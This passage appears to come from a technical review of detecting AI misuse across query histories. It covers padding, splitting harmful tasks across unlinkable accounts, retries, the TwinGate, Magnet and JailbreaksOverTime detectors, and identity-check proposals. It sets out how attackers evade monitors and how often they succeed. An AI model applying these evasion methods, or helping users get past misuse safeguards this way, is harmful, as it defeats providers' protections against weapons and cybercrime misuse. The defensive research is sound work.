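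The attacker's need for useful answers can prevent this. Suppose a task takes 300 technical queries, and only one harmless account in a thousand sends that many. Accounts with at least 300 technical queries include every attacker but only 0.1% of harmless users, so the distance between attackers' and harmless users' histories is at least 0.999. Padding can't change this, because the technical queries stay in the history. The attacker would have to accept fewer answers or use more accounts. For example, the attacker could use 20 accounts that send 15 technical queries each. To catch them, a detector that counts these queries would have to flag every harmless account that sends at least 15, which might be 30% of harmless accounts.

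As in Khilar's model, small differences between attack queries and harmless ones can also add up over a long history. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) derives a minimum for the distance when a detector has several texts from one source. If one text gives a distance of δ, then n independent texts give at least 1 − 2exp(−nδ²/2). In a history with u useful and e extra queries in random order, the distance per query shrinks to δu/(u + e), so the minimum becomes

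$$d\ge 1-2\exp\!\left(-\frac{\delta^2u^2}{2(u+e)}\right).$$

With δ = 0.1, a task of 600 useful queries has a minimum distance of 0.90 without padding, 0.55 with 600 padding queries and 0.06 with 1,800. A task of 1,200 useful queries has a minimum distance of 0.82 with 1,800 padding queries. The true distance may be larger, but the formula assumes that queries are independent, and in real conversations they aren't.

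### Attacks from accounts that nobody can link

An attacker who needs many useful answers can spread the queries over several accounts. Sun and colleagues studied what happens when the provider can't link those accounts. They built 91 synthetic cybersecurity tasks, each with an unauthorised goal. AI services refused the whole task, and the attacker's own model couldn't complete it alone, but the monitored service answered each piece separately. They also collected 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces and tested that the answers did the same job.

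A policy could refuse at most 1% of these harmless requests and at most 0.5% of unrelated traffic. The researchers compared ten policies. One applied no defence, and eight were realistic detectors, including TwinGate, which Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) designed to group related requests in anonymous traffic. The tenth had privileged access to an exact list of which piece each request would provide.

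The table gives results for held-out task families, with one attempt at each piece. The researchers set the thresholds on other families.

| Policy | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests for the same pieces refused |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% |
| Word patterns in the current request | 100% | 0% |
| Granite Guardian, a safety classifier for single requests | 99.0% | 0.3% |
| TwinGate | 100% | 0% |
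| Groups of similar requests, checked by a language model | 100% | 0% |
| Running summary of related requests | 2.5% | 64.7% |
| Language model with descriptions of the protected tasks | 48.6% | 19.0% |
| Language model with a record of the pieces requested | 100% | 0% |
| Match to the nearest known piece, with a running record | 83.5% | 4.6% |
| Exact record of the pieces across all accounts | 0% | 25.5% |

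Every policy within both caps let at least 99% of attacks succeed. Choosing thresholds on the test families barely helped. The best policy at the 1% cap still let 96.3% of attacks succeed.

Attack success also depended on the number of harmless requests for the same pieces. When there were about twelve harmless requests for each attacking request, attacks on every policy within the caps succeeded at least 99.4% of the time after one attempt and 100% after two. When there was only one harmless request for each attacking request, two detectors within the caps held attack success to 39.8% and 65.0% after one attempt, but it rose to 84.2% and 100% by the fifth.

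Five of the eight scoring methods separated the pieces from ordinary traffic with an AUC of about 0.97 or higher. But after the researchers removed an opening passage that appeared only in the harmless requests, no method did much better than chance at identifying which requests belonged to an attack.

An attack fails if one piece is missing, so a policy could block every attack by refusing everyone one piece of each task. With about four pieces per task and one harmless request for each piece, it would refuse 25% of harmless requests. A policy that may refuse only 1% can do this only 4% of the time, so 96% of attacks succeed. Sun and colleagues prove that no policy can do better in this case if it can't distinguish the attacker's requests from the others.

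Attacks are easier to stop without refusing harmless requests when legitimate customers are recognisable. To stop every attack, an ideal policy had to refuse about 0.8% of the harmless requests for a piece when those requests came from a familiar group of accounts and attackers used new ones, compared with 17.5% when everyone used new accounts.

Retries help the attacker even in the easier case. At the 1% cap, attack success rises from zero to 37% with two attempts and 92% with sixteen. Part of this rise occurs because honest users also retry, and the cap counts each wrongful refusal separately. If each honest user counts only once, the limit in this model stays the same however many attempts there are. Counting this way does not protect against an attacker who learns which requests get through, and real detectors did badly even with one retry. In a favourable test, attacks on the word-pattern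 detector succeeded 8.75% of the time at first and 98.75% after one retry.

Sun and colleagues conclude that providers need evidence from outside the requests, such as reliable links between accounts. Without that evidence, providers have to make it harder to create new identities and retry, or control how people use the answers. For example, a provider might run code in a restricted environment instead of giving it to the user.

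The conclusion assumes that attackers can get unlinkable accounts, combine answers elsewhere and retry with little effort, and that honest users ask for the same pieces in ways the provider can't distinguish. Public data don't show how often all these conditions hold. The unseen families contained only 23 tasks, and four of the detectors used a language model with 2 billion parameters. A better model might recognise the pieces more accurately, but the policy with the exact list also exceeded the cap.

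### Remembering different evidence

Where a provider can link one person's sessions, it can keep a record that padding doesn't dilute. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, propose counting the components of a harmful capability that each user has gathered. Experts first list what each kind of attack requires. For phishing, the list might include a fake login form, an email template and hosting instructions. After each session, a language model reads the AI's answers and marks which components they contain. If $v_j$ is the resulting list of zeros and ones for session j, the user's record is

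$$V=v_1\lor v_2\lor\cdots\lor v_n,$$

where ∨ means that a component counts as present if any session produced it. Magnet flags the user when the record covers a large enough share of the components of one attack. A harmless query adds nothing to this record and can't remove anything from it.

Isak and Dressman tested Magnet on 336 scenarios that included ordinary conversations and failed attack attempts. They compared it with a detector that judges each session separately and one that judges each user's 20 most suspicious messages together. Magnet's precision in the table can be calculated from its other two figures.

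| Detector | Precision | True-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0% |
| 20 most suspicious messages | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% |
| Magnet | about 95% | 75.0% | 84.0% |

Most of the improvement comes from reading across sessions. If half the scenarios were attacks, Magnet's three-point lead in the true-positive rate amounts to only about five attacks and could be due to chance. Under the same assumption, Magnet's false-positive rate is about 3.6%, or 36,000 wrongly flagged users in a million.

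The researchers did test longer obfuscation by adding more and more harmless sessions to the attacks. F1 stayed fairly stable for all the detectors, so there is little reason from this test to prefer Magnet to the list of 20 messages. In another test, they filled histories with copies of one attack session. With 25 times as many copies, the list's true-positive rate fell from 59% to 43%, and Magnet's from 73% to 66%. Removing duplicates, as Brown and colleagues did in their monitor, might protect the list too. The attackers in these tests did not adapt to the detector and used only one account each.

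A permanent record can also cause false alarms about harmless users. Suppose an attack has four components, and each harmless session has an independent 1% chance of producing each of them. After 50 sessions, about 2% of harmless users have all four on record, and after 300 sessions, 82% do. Isak and Dressman don't report how false alarms change as harmless users' histories grow. Deleting old components from the record would reduce false alarms, but it would also help attackers who work slowly.

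TwinGate doesn't need user accounts. It uses two encoders to turn each request into two lists of numbers, which it stores. The first list comes from an ordinary text encoder and represents the request's literal meaning. If a new request nearly repeats an earlier one, TwinGate repeats its earlier decision. Otherwise, it uses the list from the second encoder, which is trained to place pieces of the same harmful goal close together even when their subjects differ. TwinGate blocks the request if this list is close enough to that of any earlier request. Training also moves harmful requests away from harmless ones, but it doesn't pull related harmless requests together. A version that did so performed much worse.

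TwinGate caught more than 76% of attacks with goals kept out of its training, while blocking less than 0.2% of harmless requests. An attack counted as caught if TwinGate blocked at least one piece. In a test with one version of each attack, the first block came at piece 2.65 on average, so the attacker usually got one or two answers before being blocked.

The TwinGate paper tested its detector with limited memory and the pieces of an attack placed as far apart as possible in the traffic. By merging similar old requests, TwinGate kept most of its performance with a memory a quarter the size of the traffic, but it did much worse with a tenth. An attacker that could keep trying succeeded 99% of the time without a defence and 9% with TwinGate, and additional attempts barely helped. Failed attempts stayed in the memory and made later ones easier to recognise. Rewording the requests raised the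 success rate to 16%, and full access to the encoder raised it to 18%. When the attacker mixed harmless text into the same request, the rate was at most 10%. None of these tests varied the number of separate harmless queries, though in anonymous traffic such queries would mainly take up memory.

The study of unlinkable accounts, which shares two authors with TwinGate, reached a far less favourable result. TwinGate settings within both caps blocked no attacks, and settings that met only the 1% cap blocked 43–63% of ordinary traffic. The tasks differed from those in TwinGate's training data, which may explain part of the gap. The new test also included harmless requests for exactly the same pieces that attackers requested, which TwinGate's original test did not. Providers should therefore check how much ordinary traffic such a detector blocks and how often honest users need the same answers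 as attackers.

### Updating the detector after deployment

Detection rates can also fall because attackers find new methods, even without putting in more effort. Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, collected about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month's data missed 0.2% of attacks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

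The researchers then retrained the detector every week without new human labels. The detector's current version labelled the week's prompts, and the researchers added those labels to the training data as if they were correct. The next table compares this method with others at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| Training after the first month | Jailbreaks caught |
|---|---|
| None | 95.8% |
| Weekly, with the detector's own labels | 99.7% |
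| Weekly, with human labels for every prompt | 99.7% |

Self-training needs a good initial detector. When the detector started with only one week of human-labelled data, it caught 97.5% of jailbreaks with self-training, slightly fewer than the 98.0% it caught without retraining, at a false-positive rate of 1%. Self-training on only the half of each week's prompts that the detector was least certain about gave 97.8%, which was also no better than not retraining.

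The dataset also favours self-labelling because about 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from combining 76 templates with different harmful requests, so the same templates kept recurring. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers did not adapt to the detector.

Self-labelling could be harmful if attackers suddenly add much more padding to their query histories. In the invented table of training and test budgets, a detector trained with five extra queries caught 22% of attackers who used up to fifty. At that rate, it would label 78 of every 100 such attacks as harmless and add them to the training data. Gradual increases would be safer, because the detector would still recognise most attacks at each step. Human reviewers can reduce the risk by checking a random sample of long, unflagged histories before the next round of training.

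Piet and colleagues also built a system that finds unfamiliar jailbreaks by their effects. When a prompt produced a harmful answer, a language model separated the suspected jailbreak from the request. The system then tried the jailbreak with ten other harmful requests and flagged it if the answers covered at least five types of harm. On two kinds of computer-generated jailbreak absent from the training data, it caught 51% and 79% of those that had produced harmful answers, while the self-trained detector caught 10% and 14%. Investigators reviewing query histories could similarly examine what an account obtained and use their findings to correct the training labels.

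### Identity checks and higher prices

Providers can also make repeated attempts riskier and more expensive for attackers. *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, a proposal from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes how this could work for biology questions that might help someone build a weapon. The provider would remove the relevant knowledge from its main model and offer it through a separate service. Customers would have to show identification, such as a passport, and might pay five times the usual price. Automated monitors would send the most suspicious queries to human experts. The provider would ban anyone it caught seeking a weapon and report them to the authorities.

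Under this arrangement, a weak detector might be enough. Suppose the monitors send 0.1% of harmless queries to the experts and catch only 5% of harmful ones. If a task needs 100 harmful queries, the chance of catching the attacker at least once is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%.

Like the earlier formula for repeated attempts, this calculation assumes independent chances, so it overstates detection if some attackers have a disguise that always works. Redwood Research acknowledges that the plan fails against someone who can consistently fool the monitors. The plan also has a drawback for honest customers, since one who sends 100 queries has a 9.5% chance that an expert reads at least one of them.

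Identity checks matter because a banned attacker could otherwise open another account. Suppose the attacker loses one account and one answer each time a query is detected. Getting 100 answers past monitors that catch 5% of queries would then take about six accounts. At $10 each, these would cost about $60, far less than the $2,000 the result is worth in the earlier cost example. The attack would become unprofitable only if each account cost more than about $320. A passport check might raise the price that far, unless attackers can use stolen documents or buy accounts that have already passed the check.

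Raising the price per query deters attackers less when a successful attack is worth more to them. The attacker in the earlier example escaped the monitor by sending 900 queries, which would cost $18 at two cents each and $90 at ten cents each. To make the attack unprofitable, the provider would have to charge about $2.20 per query. An honest customer who sends 1,000 queries a month would then pay $2,200 instead of $20.

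Identity checks exclude people without accepted documents and may deter those with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as journalists. They also create records that criminals could steal. Redwood Research recognises that privacy concerns could block such monitoring on a provider's main service, but argues that customers should not expect queries to powerful models to be private. Sun and colleagues mention privacy-preserving credentials, which could let a provider limit how many accounts a person holds without learning who they are.

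A separate service limits these burdens to customers who need the dangerous knowledge. This separation works less well for hacking, because the main model probably has to be good at programming. Redwood Research suggests that providers estimate the total damage from cybercrime committed using the main service and require users to identify themselves if the damage passes a set level.

### Matching the measure to the cause

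Earlier tests can distinguish the four causes of a fall in detection: dilution, marks of the training attacker, narrow training data and a badly fitting threshold. The table adds problems that appear after deployment or across accounts. The measures near the top of the table affect honest users least, so it makes sense to try them first.

| What the developers find | What to try | Main drawback |
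|---|---|---|
| Detection recovers when they reset the threshold on harmless histories of the same length | Separate thresholds for different lengths | Needs many long harmless histories |
| Detection falls when they add harmless queries, but not when they add task queries | Keep the most suspicious queries, or count components | Long harmless histories also collect suspicious items |
| The detector flags the padding alone, or misses padding from a new source | Vary the padding and use stronger training attackers | More computation, and possibly more false alarms |
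| Detection improves with a wider range of attacks at the same budget | Add tasks and disguises that still work | Misses attacks that nobody has thought of |
| Detection falls over several months at the same budget | Retrain regularly, with human checks on some labels | The detector's own mistakes can enter the training data |
| Each account looks ordinary, but several together complete a task | Group related requests, or link accounts through payment or identity | Less privacy, and honest users with similar needs look suspicious |
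| Attackers get through by trying again | Review and ban accounts, and make new ones costly | Wrongful bans, and harder access for everyone |
| Attacks still look like harmless use after all of these changes | Restrict access to the dangerous capability, or control how people use the answers | Honest users lose some of the service |
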